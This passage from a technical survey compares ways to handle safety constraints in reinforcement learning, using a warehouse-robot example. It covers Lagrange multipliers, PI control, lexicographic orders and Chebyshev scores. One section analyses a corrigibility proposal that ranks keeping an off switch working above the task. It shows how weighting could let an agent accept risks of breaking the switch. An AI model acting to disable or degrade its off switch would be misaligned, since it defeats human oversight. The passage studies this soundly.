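new λ = λ + η(C − d) + ω(C − previous C),

again with a minimum of zero. If harm is over the limit but falling, the last term is negative and holds the multiplier back. The term acts as proportional control, so engineers call the combination a PI controller, for proportional and integral. Stooke and colleagues also add a derivative term that responds to the trend in harm, which makes it a PID controller. This damped the swings in their button task and greatly reduced violations. On a later benchmark, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) found that a PID version of a Lagrangian algorithm earned about the same reward as the ordinary version and entered the most unsafe range less often.

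An older remedy changes the objective itself. The augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the square of the violation:

R − λ(C − d) − (c/2)(C − d)²,

where c sets the strength of the extra term. (For a policy far enough inside the limit, the method stops applying the square, so that it doesn't punish unnecessary safety.) This is no longer a weighted sum, and it can select careful driving. At λ = 0.8 and c = 0.2, fast scores 3.6, slow 5.6 and careful 6. If the warehouse algorithm starts from λ = 0 with this objective, the robot drives fast for three rounds, the multiplier reaches 0.54, and the robot switches to careful. Its harm is then exactly at the limit, so the multiplier stops moving.

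Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that the two remedies are closely related. The augmented Lagrangian pushes the policy in the same direction as an ordinary Lagrangian with a multiplier of λ + c(C − d), and PI control adds the same kind of correction to the multiplier. If the requirement is an equality and ω = c, the two methods follow the same sequence of training steps from matching starting points. If it is an inequality, the sequences differ, but both methods can settle at the same solutions.

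In the cosine example, with a limit of 0.6 on sin x and the coefficient fixed at the correct multiplier, the desired solution was a local maximum with curvature −1.25. The extra squared term adds 0.64c to the curvature, so for any c above about 1.95 the solution becomes a local minimum and gradient descent can converge to it. For a limit of 0.8, c has to exceed about 4.6.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that, with strong enough damping, the algorithm can settle at every well-behaved local solution of the constrained problem and nowhere else. The guarantee holds only if training starts close enough to the solution, which may not be the best one overall. The damping needed depends on the solution, which the designer doesn't know in advance. Too much damping makes the problem badly conditioned and can slow training.

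The equivalence also requires the algorithm to update the multiplier after every gradient step. If the warehouse robot retrained fully between updates, PI control would never select careful driving, because each round would still end at the best policy for some fixed weight. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in this case.

### Averaging, or leaving the multiplier running

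A designer who accepts randomisation can use the oscillation. If the robot picks one of the policies from rounds 5 to 9 at random before each shift, it produces the 40/60 mixture. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that this requires averaging the policies themselves. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks generally doesn't give a network that behaves like a mixture of them, and storing a network from every round is impractical.

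They instead treat the multiplier λ as part of the agent's state. They train a single policy that receives both the situation and the current λ, and learns the best behaviour for every value of λ. After training, the policy stays fixed, but at the end of each period the system compares the measured harm with the limit, updates λ and passes it to the policy.

The multiplier λ then keeps track of past harm. In the warehouse, as long as λ never reaches zero, it equals η times the amount by which total harm so far exceeds four points per shift. When the excess grows large enough that λ passes 0.8, the robot drives slowly until the excess has come back down.

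Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove two guarantees for this procedure. Over an unlimited run, the average of each limited quantity satisfies its limit with probability one, and the expected average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest amount by which a single step can miss a limit in either direction. If each shift counts as one step, B is 6 and the loss is at most 0.03 × 36/2 = 0.54 deliveries, though the cycle above loses nothing. The theorem assumes that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, that each period gives an unbiased estimate of long-run harm, and that the agent has learned the best policy for each multiplier.

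The theorem doesn't guarantee that the designer will ever have an optimal policy. They can't freeze λ and deploy the resulting policy, because the policy at any single λ may break the limit. The theorem also doesn't guarantee anything about one shift.

An ordinary Lagrangian algorithm that never stops training can also meet the limits on average, but it reacts late because it has to relearn its behaviour after each switch. In the monitoring task, its policy changed about 8,000 training runs after the multiplier crossed the critical value, whereas the state-augmented agent switched immediately. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested their method on a larger version of the task, in which the agent had to watch four regions for 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time. All 100 test runs met all four requirements. The agent could earn no other reward in this test, so the results provide little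 evidence of how much reward the method gives up.

Newer work drops the moving multiplier and adds the accumulated violation to the state. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) argue in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that a moving multiplier keeps changing the reward the agent learns from, which weakens the provable guarantees. In their method, the reward rule stays fixed, and the penalty for a further violation depends on how much violation the agent has already accumulated. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the lost reward and the total violation after T steps both grow roughly as √T. Earlier efficient methods guaranteed only about T^(2/3). After a million steps, these bounds are 1,000 and 10,000 respectively, ignoring constants and logarithms.

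Recording harm in the state also makes it possible to limit the harm in a single run. Jiang, Mai and colleagues penalise only runs whose total harm exceeds the limit. With a limit of four, careful driving incurs no penalty, so it scores higher than fast driving at every penalty weight above 0.6. They also derive a weight that is always large enough to keep the chance of exceeding the limit below a chosen level. To keep that chance below 10 per cent in the warehouse, their formula gives a weight of 15, which is far more than necessary there because the formula covers the worst case.

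### Do constraints work better for neural networks?

Ramirez and colleagues tested the Lagrangian method on the cosine problem. With PI updates, which add damping, it found the correct solution at every limit they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. Without damping, it either oscillated or got stuck at one end.

Their second test was closer to ordinary machine learning. They trained a linear classifier on 400 points, 200 from each of two classes, and required the average predicted probability of the first class to be at least 70 per cent. A classifier that gets nearly everything right gives an average of about 50 per cent, so meeting the requirement lowers accuracy. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as penalty coefficients and as step sizes for the multiplier.

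| Setting | Average probability | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, coefficient 0 | 50.0% | 99.75% |
| Penalty, coefficient 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% |
| Penalty, coefficient 2.15 | 75.0% | 74% |
| Penalty, coefficient 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.25% |
| Lagrangian, 15 of the 20 step sizes | 69.9–70.0% | 84.25% |

None of the 20 coefficients hit the target. The closest one overshot it and lost about ten points of accuracy compared with the Lagrangian method. Only the five smallest step sizes failed, and one of those was zero, at which the multiplier can't move at all. (Several of the successful runs ended a few hundredths of a point below 70 per cent, which Ramirez and colleagues count as meeting it.)

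This is good evidence that the step size is easier to set than the coefficient, but weaker evidence that a penalty can't work. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep between 1 and 2.15 may well find a coefficient that works, and the multiplier in their successful runs ended at 1.83, inside that interval. A designer with this classifier could search the interval in a few minutes, since each run took five to six seconds. The cosine problem is better evidence that a penalty can't reach some solutions, because no sweep would help there.

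Their argument about step sizes is more convincing than the count of successes. A poor step size makes the algorithm slow or unstable at solving the designer's problem, while a poor penalty coefficient changes the problem. With a stated target, the designer can at least see which runs failed.

Using a constraint adds little computation. Constrained training took 5.2 per cent longer for the classifier and 1.6 per cent longer for a network with a limit on its density. Both differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, or smaller. A constrained run that hits its target the first time takes far less computation than the seven penalised runs used in the earlier search for a density of 50 per cent.

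### The case for keeping penalties

Ramirez and colleagues consider five objections to their position and largely accept the first, that many quantities are preferences with no natural threshold. If a designer would always like less jitter in a robot's arm, any limit on jitter is arbitrary. It treats all jitter below the limit as equally good, and it rules out behavior that slightly exceeds the limit even if that behavior earns far more reward. They recommend penalties or multi-objective methods for preferences, and constraints for requirements.

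The next two objections are that a fixed penalty is convenient and that it is often good enough. Ramirez and colleagues reply that the Lagrangian method keeps most of the same training pipeline, and that software libraries supply the rest. They add that an acceptable trade-off isn't the same as meeting a requirement. This reply is convincing when somebody will check the requirement, as with a legal limit, but the convenience of a penalty matters more when nobody will.

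The fourth objection is that constrained problems are hard to solve. Training estimates harm from small batches of data, so the multiplier follows a noisy signal, and the algorithm may oscillate or diverge. Damping helps but adds more settings to tune. Ramirez and colleagues answer that the penalised problem is just as noisy and non-convex, and that using a penalty moves the difficulty into choosing the coefficient. They concede that current constrained methods often need tuning for each new problem, and they call for more robust ones. For some requirements, a designer can avoid multipliers, for example by building the limit into a network's output layer so that it holds throughout training.

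If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps growing. Ramirez and colleagues, who mention this case only briefly, regard the growth as a useful warning, but someone has to be watching for it. Suppose shelves in the warehouse cause one point of harm per shift whatever the robot does, and the owner sets a limit of half a point. As λ grows, deliveries count for less and less, and the robot ends up minimising harm however few deliveries it makes. A fixed penalty would have kept some balance between deliveries and harm.

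The last objection is that a system can meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues correctly reply that penalties have the same weakness, but this doesn't remove the problem, which they list among the open questions. Designers can leave a safety margin by training with a stricter limit than the one they need. How much reward this loses depends on the policies available. If the warehouse owner needs a limit of four points and trains with 3.5, a robot that may randomise loses 0.4 deliveries per shift, while a deterministic robot can no longer drive carefully and loses two.

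## What does putting safety strictly first gain and cost?

An owner who doesn't know how little harm is attainable may set a limit that no policy can meet. The owner could instead ask for the least possible harm and, among the policies that achieve it, the most deliveries. This is a lexicographic order, in which a lower-priority objective counts only among options that tie on every higher-priority one. The name comes from the way dictionaries sort words, where the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter.

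When avoiding harm comes first, the warehouse robot drives slowly, because that is the only one of the three policies that does no harm. It would still drive slowly even if driving fast made a million deliveries. The order also breaks the tie between driving slowly and never leaving the dock, because driving slowly makes more deliveries.

In a thresholded lexicographic order, improving a higher-priority objective stops counting once it reaches a set level. If harm counts only above four points, careful and slow tie on harm, and careful wins because it makes more deliveries. Limiting harm to four points gives the same result, but the two rules differ when no option meets that limit.

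| Rule | Original warehouse | Every policy does five more points of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm first | Slow | Slow |
| Harm first, counted only above four points | Careful | Slow |
| Harm must not exceed four points | Careful | No policy qualifies |

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) recommends strict orders for designers who want an agent to be as safe as possible but don't know how safe it can be. A strict order acts like a cap on harm set at the lowest attainable level, but the designer doesn't have to find that level first. The drawback is that the robot gives up any number of deliveries to avoid even one scratch, which an owner with a limit of four points wouldn't ask for.

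### Can a large weight do the same job?

With a finite list of policies, it can. Let M be the largest difference in reward between any two policies and δ the smallest non-zero difference in harm. If λ is greater than M/δ, a policy with less harm always scores higher, because the harm it avoids is worth more than any reward it could lose. In the warehouse, M is 8 and δ is 4, so every weight above 2 reproduces the harm-first ranking of slow, careful, fast. (A weight above 1 is enough here.)

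However, the designer has to know M. If the fast policy made 100 deliveries with the same ten points of harm, it would score higher than slow at every weight below 9.6, but the lexicographic order would still select slow. In *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) likewise point out that when rewards for several subtasks are added up, a large enough low-priority reward overrides a high-priority one.

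If harm can be arbitrarily small, no finite penalty weight has the same effect as putting safety strictly first. The robot whose reward was the square of its speed and whose harm was the cube slowed down as λ rose but never stopped, whereas it does stop when minimizing harm comes first.

### Why no single score can express a strict order

The difference is sharper when outcomes are uncertain. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows when a goal is equivalent to maximising the expected total of one reward. It lists five conditions on a person's preferences, four of which come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. One of the four is continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

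A strict order violates continuity. Suppose A is an improved slow policy with five deliveries and no harm, B is the ordinary slow policy with four deliveries and no harm, and C is fast, with 12 deliveries and ten points of harm. Harm first ranks them A, B, C. Now consider a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise:

1. If p is less than 1, the gamble has some expected harm, so it is worse than B.
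2. If p equals 1, the gamble is simply A, which is better than B.
3. No value of p therefore makes the gamble exactly as good as B.

If each outcome had a score u, and gambles ranked by their average scores, there would be such a value, namely

p = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)).

So no such score exists. Raising the weight λ only moves the break-even point. One extra delivery justifies a 1 in 993 chance of driving fast at λ = 100, and a chance of about one in a million at λ = 100,000.

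Even a score that isn't an average can't rank every gamble safety first. At every level of expected harm strictly between 0 and 10, there are two warehouse gambles with different numbers of deliveries. At two points of harm, for example, mixing slow with careful gives 5 deliveries and mixing slow with fast gives 5.6. The scores of the two gambles would mark the ends of an interval, and intervals for different levels of harm couldn't overlap, because less harm always scores higher. Each interval would then contain a fraction of two whole numbers that no other interval contained, which is impossible because there are more levels of harm between 0 and 10 than there are such fractions.

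These arguments concern the ranking of all gambles, but a designer may need only the top choice. With a weight above 0.8, slow still ranks above every other mixture of the three warehouse policies, though the weighted sum ranks some of those mixtures differently from the strict order.

Bowling and colleagues note that in 1953 Melvin Hausner extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to several dimensions by dropping the continuity condition. A strict order over expected harm and deliveries still satisfies another condition, independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never reverses their ranking. A threshold on expected harm violates independence as well as continuity. If only harm above four points counts, careful beats fast. But if each is used on 40 per cent of shifts, with slow on the rest, the mixture with fast makes 7.2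 deliveries at four points of harm, and the mixture with careful makes only 4.8. Neither mixture exceeds four points, so the one with fast ranks higher. Bowling and colleagues give a similar reversal for constrained problems.

If avoiding harm comes strictly first, no reward can justify adding even a one-in-a-trillion chance of scratching a shelf. Any robot that moves has some chance of scratching a shelf, so it should stay in its dock unless staying there is just as risky. Two actions rarely carry exactly the same risk, so deliveries would hardly ever affect the robot's decisions. Practical algorithms avoid this problem by treating small differences in risk as ties.

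### Learning with a tolerance

The simplest algorithm of Skalse and colleagues keeps a separate estimate for each objective of how much return an action will bring from the current state onwards. It then chooses an action as follows:

1. With a small probability that shrinks over time, it picks an action at random, to explore.
2. Otherwise it finds the best estimate for the first objective and discards every action that falls short of it by more than a tolerance, τ.
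3. It filters the remaining actions by the second objective in the same way, then by the third, and so on.
4. It picks at random among the actions that are left.

Suppose the warehouse robot can enter one of three aisles. It estimates that the first will lead to 0.02 points of harm and three deliveries, the second to 0.05 points and four deliveries, and the third to 1.3 points and seven deliveries. With τ = 0.1, the first two aisles pass the harm filter and the robot takes the second. With τ = 0.01, only the first aisle passes. The algorithm updates its estimates after each step. In one version, the update for deliveries assumes that the robot will choose its next action only from those that pass the harm filter.

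Skalse and colleagues prove that this converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the rewards must be bounded. Later rewards must count for less than earlier ones, or else every policy must eventually end the run. The learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace, which also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Finally, the tolerance must be greater than zero but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of two actions in any state, for any objective. (This presumably means the smallest non-zero difference, because otherwise a single tie would make the condition impossible to meet.)

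A designer generally can't check the last condition beforehand, since the true values are what the agent is trying to learn. Skalse and colleagues therefore also prove a weaker guarantee for any tolerance. In the long run, the policy falls short of the lexicographically optimal one by at most

τ / (1 − γ)

on each of the first two objectives, where γ is the factor by which rewards lose value at each step. With τ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the bound is five points of harm, which is more than the warehouse owner's limit of four. A concession that looks negligible at one step can add up if the agent makes it at every step. For a third objective there is no guarantee at all, because the slack on the first two can let in actions that are arbitrarily bad for it.

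A second family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly and uses Lagrange multipliers. These algorithms improve the first objective, then improve the second under the constraint that the first falls no more than a shrinking tolerance below the level reached so far. They set the constraint level themselves during training.

Skalse and colleagues compared three of their priority algorithms, which minimised cost first and maximised reward second, with three constrained algorithms on three simulated tasks. They ran each algorithm ten times on each task.

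- In a pole-balancing task with a cart that should stay inside a safe region, all the priority algorithms and two of the constrained ones became quite safe. The value-based priority algorithm earned the most reward of these five. The other two priority algorithms cut cost further and earned the least.
- In a grid with unsafe squares and random disturbances, the value-based algorithm was the safest of all but earned no reward. The other two priority algorithms earned the most reward and were about as safe as the two better constrained ones.
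- At a busy road junction, every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, although they all learned to reach their destination more often.

The grid result shows the drawback of strict priority, since the safest agent was useless. Skalse and colleagues describe the junction result as failing gracefully, because an agent that can't improve its first objective still improves its second. That is reasonable if the first objective really can't be improved. But a designer who put safety first would not want a car on the road that crashes as often as a random driver, even if it arrives more often, and might prefer a method that reports failure. None of these algorithms guarantees safety during training either.

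The constrained algorithms each had a limit to meet, so they were solving slightly different problems, and the comparison can't establish which approach is better in general. But it shows that strict priorities can compete with constraints on small tasks.

### Why thresholds break the usual learning rule

Skalse and colleagues measure their tolerance from the best attainable value. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, call this a slack and contrast it with a fixed threshold. For example, a slack might allow any journey up to 20 per cent slower than the fastest route, while a threshold might allow any journey of up to 30 minutes. In the threshold method, every objective except the last has a threshold. The method treats any value better than the threshold as equal to it, then applies the ordinary lexicographic order.

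Most value-based learning relies on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. This works only if the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, a condition that can fail when there is a threshold.

Suppose the warehouse robot reaches a junction where the left aisle brings five deliveries and three points of harm, and the right aisle brings one delivery and no harm. If the threshold is four points of total harm, the robot should go left if it has done no harm yet and right if it has already done two points. A value estimate based only on the junction can't produce both choices. Tercan and Prabhu credit a 2011 paper by Peter Vamplew and colleagues with showing that thresholded Q-learning, the standard algorithm for these orders, fails when the thresholded objective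 builds up along the way.

They found a second kind of failure, in which the first objective is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid bad tiles on the way. This example puts the task ahead of safety, but the difficulty comes from ranking the objectives, whichever one concerns safety. In a small maze, the direct route crosses bad tiles and a short detour avoids them. The agent earns a reward of R only at the goal, so an action that takes more steps to get there has a lower value.

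When the threshold is fixed at the full reward, only the last step reaches it. Everywhere else the agent takes the fastest route to the goal, even over bad tiles. If later rewards don't lose value, every action reaches the threshold, so nothing makes the agent go to the goal.

A slack must be at least γ(1 − γ²)R to allow the detour, but less than (1 − γ)R to stop the agent from wandering away when it is next to the goal. At γ = 0.9, these limits are 0.171R and 0.1R, so no slack meets both. Tercan and Prabhu calculate that a slack can meet both only if γ is below about 0.62, but designers usually set γ close to 1.

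Even when the agent reaches the goal, using a single threshold or slack for the whole maze can produce the wrong detours. In a longer maze with two severe and two mild rows of bad tiles, a sensible agent would walk around the severe rows and through the mild ones. A threshold low enough to allow a detour at the start also allows every later one, because values rise towards the goal. A slack large enough to allow a detour near the end also allows every earlier one.

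### Repairs for thresholded orders

Tercan and Prabhu's main repair trains the policy directly instead of learning values. At each update, their algorithm finds the most important objective still below its threshold and calculates the gradient, the direction of change that improves that objective fastest. If following the gradient would harm a more important objective, the algorithm turns the direction until it improves both objectives. The algorithm needs an adjustable safety margin because a direction that is harmless for an infinitely small step can still do harm over the larger steps taken in training.

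With avoiding bad tiles as the first objective, seven of ten training runs found a policy that succeeded in 90 per cent of test episodes. With reaching the goal first, only four of ten did. Thresholded Q-learning can't solve either task, so this is progress, but the mazes are tiny. On a separate benchmark with six objectives, the method found the desired outcome only with a suitable nonzero margin.

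A smaller repair keeps the value estimates but calculates those for the first objective as if the agent will next take the acceptable action with the highest estimated value for the second. This removes the false expectation that the agent will later head straight for the goal. But when the estimates rise above the threshold, the assumed behaviour changes, which can push them back below it, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. A buffer can stop the behaviour from cycling, but the final policy then depends on how training started.

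The most reliable fix, as with limits on the harm in a single run, is to add the unused allowance to the agent's state. Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a driver who wants the most enjoyable trip possible while keeping road tolls within a fixed budget paid by the company. The agent collects its reward as usual, but receives a penalty if it ends over budget. The penalty includes a constant larger than the total reward any trip could bring, so every trip within the budget scores higher than every trip over it. The warehouse could do the same with a constant of 13, since no shift brings more than 12 deliveries. The result is an ordinary problem with one reward, so the usual convergence proofs apply.

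Here too, a large enough penalty can imitate a priority order if the designer can bound the reward. Training may still be difficult, because an agent that hasn't yet learned to stay within budget can avoid the penalty by never finishing. With several ranked thresholds, the designer also has to find out which ones can be met together, and this may require solving a separate problem for each candidate set.

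Rietz and colleagues show that a single reward can express a priority order with slacks if it gives minus infinity to every action that a higher-priority subtask rules out. This is consistent with the continuity argument, because minus infinity isn't a real number and no gamble can offset it.

### Rescaling the safety objective

In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) applied priority orders to side effects. Their agents had a main reward and a separate penalty for disturbing their surroundings, based directly on the state of the environment. They found that errors in value estimates can make this kind of rule choose badly. If two routes are equally harmless but a noisy estimate makes one look slightly more harmful, the rule rejects that route even if it is much better for the task.

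In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) reused these small grid worlds to test what happens when an objective's scale changes. In Sokoban, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. Pushing it into a corner is quicker but irreversible, while pushing it aside takes more steps but can be undone. Agents received a main reward and a safety term. Their performance was measured by a score they did not see, which was lower if they left the box against a wall. The table shows the average score over 5,000 training episodes, with training repeated 100 times, for an equally weighted sum and for an ordering with a threshold on safety.

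| Safety term multiplied by | Weighted sum | Thresholded order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −14.98 | −14.97 |
| 0.1 | −14.99 | −14.95 |
| 1 | −14.97 | 10.76 |
| 10 | −14.95 | 10.72 |
| 100 | 10.86 | 10.49 |

Both methods are sensitive to scale. The weighted sum needed a safety term 100 times as large before the agent left the corner alone. The thresholded order worked at the original scale, for which its designers had tuned it, but failed when the term was a tenth as large. The same thing would happen in the warehouse if the owner counted only harm above four points and a new sensor reported every value at a hundredth of its size. Fast driving would then appear to do 0.1 points of harm and count as acceptable.

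A clear advantage of the thresholded order is that the size of the main reward hardly matters. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the main reward by factors from 0.01 to 100, the thresholded order's score in Sokoban stayed between 10.76 and 10.88. The weighted sum did well only at a factor of 0.01. An agent using the thresholded order therefore has no more reason to break a threshold after it finds an unexpectedly large source of reward.

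Scaling up the safety term can also lower performance, because a fixed threshold then becomes stricter in the original units. In a task where the agent carries bottles and can pick up any it drops, multiplying the term by 100 lowered the thresholded order's score from 27.09 to 14.60, while the weighted sum's score fell only from 28.76 to 27.42. A strict order with no threshold or tolerance wouldn't depend on scale, but it would give up any amount of reward to avoid a tiny increase in risk.

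### Paralysis and lost gains

An agent with a safety threshold can stop trying to do its job. In another task, an agent carrying two bottles has a 10 per cent chance of dropping one on each tile, and dropped bottles break. Early in training, the agent also explores at random, which makes every way of finishing the job look too risky. In some runs, progress on the main task stalled around episode 2,000 and recovered only around episode 4,000, as the agent explored less. Smith and colleagues attribute the stall to this problem, which Vamplew and colleagues had reported earlier.

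Smith and colleagues proposed replacing the threshold with a smooth function that always gives the task some weight. They apply a function to each objective separately and add the results. Their preferred version is

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

The function is concave, so each further gain adds less and each further loss subtracts more. To offset a loss of 1 on one objective, the agent needs a gain of about 4.6 on another. A loss of 2 requires a gain of about 594, and a loss of 3 requires about 194 million. The agent can therefore offset small losses, but large ones are almost impossible to offset.

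In the breakable-bottle task, this function scored 6.54 during training, against 1.81 for the thresholded order. It did slightly better in two of the other three tasks, and after training the two methods were about equal in those three tasks. In Sokoban, it scored −10.29 during training, against 10.76 for the thresholded order, and averaged 4.36 against 40 after training. Smith and colleagues had expected the smooth function to cope better with rescaling, but the results were mixed. This is unsurprising given the exponential, since doubling the units turns a loss of 1.5 into a loss of 3.

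Strict priority also makes an agent ignore very large gains. Smith and colleagues argue that some risk may be justified when the stakes are unusually high, and they tested for a related problem in an older scoring function that levels off as gains grow. The agents had to keep up their supplies of food and drink and could collect gold. When gold became more valuable, an agent with a logarithmic function spent about 258 of its last 5,000 steps collecting it, compared with 40 for an agent with the older function. The extra gold came with slightly less food and drink. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the reward measures, because ignoring a large gain is safer if the gain is an error in the reward.

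### Ranking the off switch above the task

Strict priority is most attractive for a few safeguards that no amount of task reward should outweigh. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), by Nayebi, applies it to corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The agent has five separate objectives, with the task ranked last. The four above it include keeping the off switch working and communicating truthfully, so that the agent can't gain by disabling the switch or misleading the person who controls it.

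The first theorem covers a single decision in which the agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or press the switch. Under the theorem's conditions, the best policy satisfies the four safety objectives and only then maximises the task reward. The proposal implements this order by giving each objective a larger weight than the next, with a much larger gap between the last safety objective and the task reward.

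A strict order suits an objective like keeping the off switch working better than it suits harm measured in points, because the switch either works or doesn't. Many actions leave it working, so they tie on that objective, and the agent can choose between them by how well they do the task. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and net benefit to people are logically independent. For example, a corrigible agent will carry out a harmful action if a person approves it.

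Uncertainty brings back the earlier difficulties. Suppose the switch has a weight of 100 and the task reward is at most 1. The agent would never gain by deliberately disabling the switch, but an action with a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking it lowers the expected score by only 0.5, which a larger task reward can outweigh. A true lexicographic order would rule out the action, but it would also let a difference of one in a billion in the switch's reliability override the whole task. A tolerance of one in a million would avoid this, but an agent that used the whole tolerance at every decision would have about a 63 per cent chance of breaking the switch within a million decisions.

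## Can non-linear scores or whole-front methods find the missing trade-offs?

A designer who finds a strict order too rigid, and has no particular limit in mind, can keep a single score but change its shape. The weighted Chebyshev score measures how far each policy falls short of an ideal point, which combines the best available value of each term. In the original warehouse the ideal is (12, 0), the deliveries of the fast policy with the harm of the slow one. The score multiplies each shortfall by a weight and keeps only the larger result:

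max( w₁(12 − R), w₂(C − 0) ).

Lower is better. With both weights at 1, the score selects careful driving, which no weighted sum can do.

| Policy | Shortfall in deliveries | Shortfall in harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Careful | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Slow | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The result holds across a range of weights. If w₁ stays at 1, careful driving wins for every w₂ between 0.6 and 2, fast driving wins below that range, and slow driving wins above it.

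On the warehouse graph, the outcomes that score k or better fill a quadrant that opens towards the top left. As k grows, the corner of the quadrant moves down and to the right, away from the ideal point, until the quadrant touches its first outcome. The corner can reach into the dent where careful lies, which a straight line can't do.

### What the Chebyshev score guarantees

Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé brought this score from evolutionary computation to reinforcement learning in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2013), and they say it can find Pareto-optimal outcomes whatever the shape of the front. The proof starts with a Pareto-optimal outcome P and an ideal point that is strictly better than P on every term. If each weight is 1 divided by P's shortfall on that term, P scores exactly 1. Any outcome that scores 1 or less has shortfalls no larger than P's, so it is at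 least as good as P on every term. Since P is Pareto-optimal, that outcome must be P itself. For careful driving, the weights are 1/6 and 1/4.

The ideal point has to be strictly better than P for this to work. For example, Geoffrion's robot slows down as λ rises but never stops. A Chebyshev score with an ideal harm of zero doesn't make it stop either, because moving very slowly reduces the shortfall in reward and does almost no harm. With an ideal harm of −0.1, some weights do make it stop. Van Moffaert and colleagues get the same effect by setting the ideal value for each objective to the best value found so far plus a small constant.

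The winner may be only weakly Pareto-optimal. Suppose the warehouse also had a clumsy policy with six deliveries and five points of harm. At equal weights it would score 6 and tie with the careful policy, which does less harm. Adding a small multiple of the summed shortfalls to the score breaks such ties, but if the multiple is too large, the score starts to miss outcomes in dents again.

The score also depends on units, as a weighted sum does. If each point of harm represented half as much damage, the harm figures would double, and careful and slow would tie at 8. The choice also depends on the ideal point, which is a less familiar problem. Suppose someone discovers a reckless policy with 20 deliveries and 40 points of harm. The ideal point moves to (20, 0), and the scores become 40 for reckless, 10 for fast, 14 for careful and 16 for slow. The robot now drives fast because of a policy that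 nobody would use. This can't happen with a weighted sum, because adding a losing option never changes the winner.

If the robot may randomise and the owner scores the average outcome, driving fast on four shifts out of nine is better still, with both shortfalls at 4.44. This mixture is the unique best option under the Chebyshev score, but can only tie for best under a weighted sum. If the owner scores each shift separately, driving carefully remains the best choice.

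### Why the agent has to remember what it has collected

With a weighted sum, whatever the robot has already earned adds the same amount to every option still open to it, so it can't affect which option is best. Non-linear scores don't add up over time like this, which is why a robot with a threshold on total harm had to keep track of the harm it had already done. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an example in which the score is the product of two totals. One option adds (1, 1) to the totals and another adds (10, 0). Counting only future rewards, the first is better, with a product of 1 against 0. But if the agent has already collected (0, 10), the second is better, with a product of 100 against 11.

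In their robot taxi example, the taxi starts in neighbourhood A with three time intervals left. It can give three rides in A (3, 0), give one ride in A and then cross over to give one in B (1, 1), or cross at once and give two rides in B (0, 2). No weighted sum selects the balanced outcome, but the geometric mean of the two totals does. To achieve that outcome, the taxi has to stay in A for its first ride and then leave. A deterministic policy that depends only on the taxi's location can't do both.

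The agent's state has to include the time left as well as what it has collected, because driving to B is pointless without enough time to give a ride there. Peng and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the end of the run and finds the best action for every combination of location, collected totals and remaining time. To keep the number of combinations finite, it rounds each total down to a multiple of a chosen value α. The computation grows with (T/α)^d, where T is the length of the run and d is the number of objectives. For a run of 100 steps with α = 1, this factor is 10,000 for two objectives and 10 billion for five.

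The resulting policy is provably close to the best possible if the score is smooth, meaning that a small change in the totals can't change the score much. The proof doesn't cover a score that drops by 20 as soon as harm passes five points.

One of the tests resembles a safety problem. An agent gathers resources on a grid with enemies, and its score is the resources collected minus the cube of any damage beyond two units. The algorithm averaged 3.4, against 1.2 for an agent trained on a weighted sum with equal weights. Tuned weights might have done better. The algorithm also lost some comparisons. In a taxi task with two groups of passengers, scored by the worse-served group, it averaged 3.0, while switching between two ready-made policies at fixed intervals averaged 4.1.

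Even with memory, an agent can choose badly when its owner cares about the score of each run, because common learning methods store the average return on each objective and apply the score to those averages. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the score is twice the first objective minus the product of the other two. One action returns (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability and scores 9 either way. Another always returns (8, −3, −3) and scores 7. But the first action's average return is (7, −3, −3), which scores only 5, so the agent learns to prefer the worse action. This happened in all but one of the trials with learning rates of 0.7 or less.

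The same mistake can occur even in a deterministic environment. If two later actions have equal scores but different returns, and the agent breaks the tie at random, it again learns an average return that neither action produces. Weighted sums avoid this mistake because the average of two returns with equal weighted sums has that same weighted sum.

### What can a single reward express?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no ordinary Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can have the same effect as a non-linear score. A designer therefore can't avoid special algorithms by replacing the score with such a reward.

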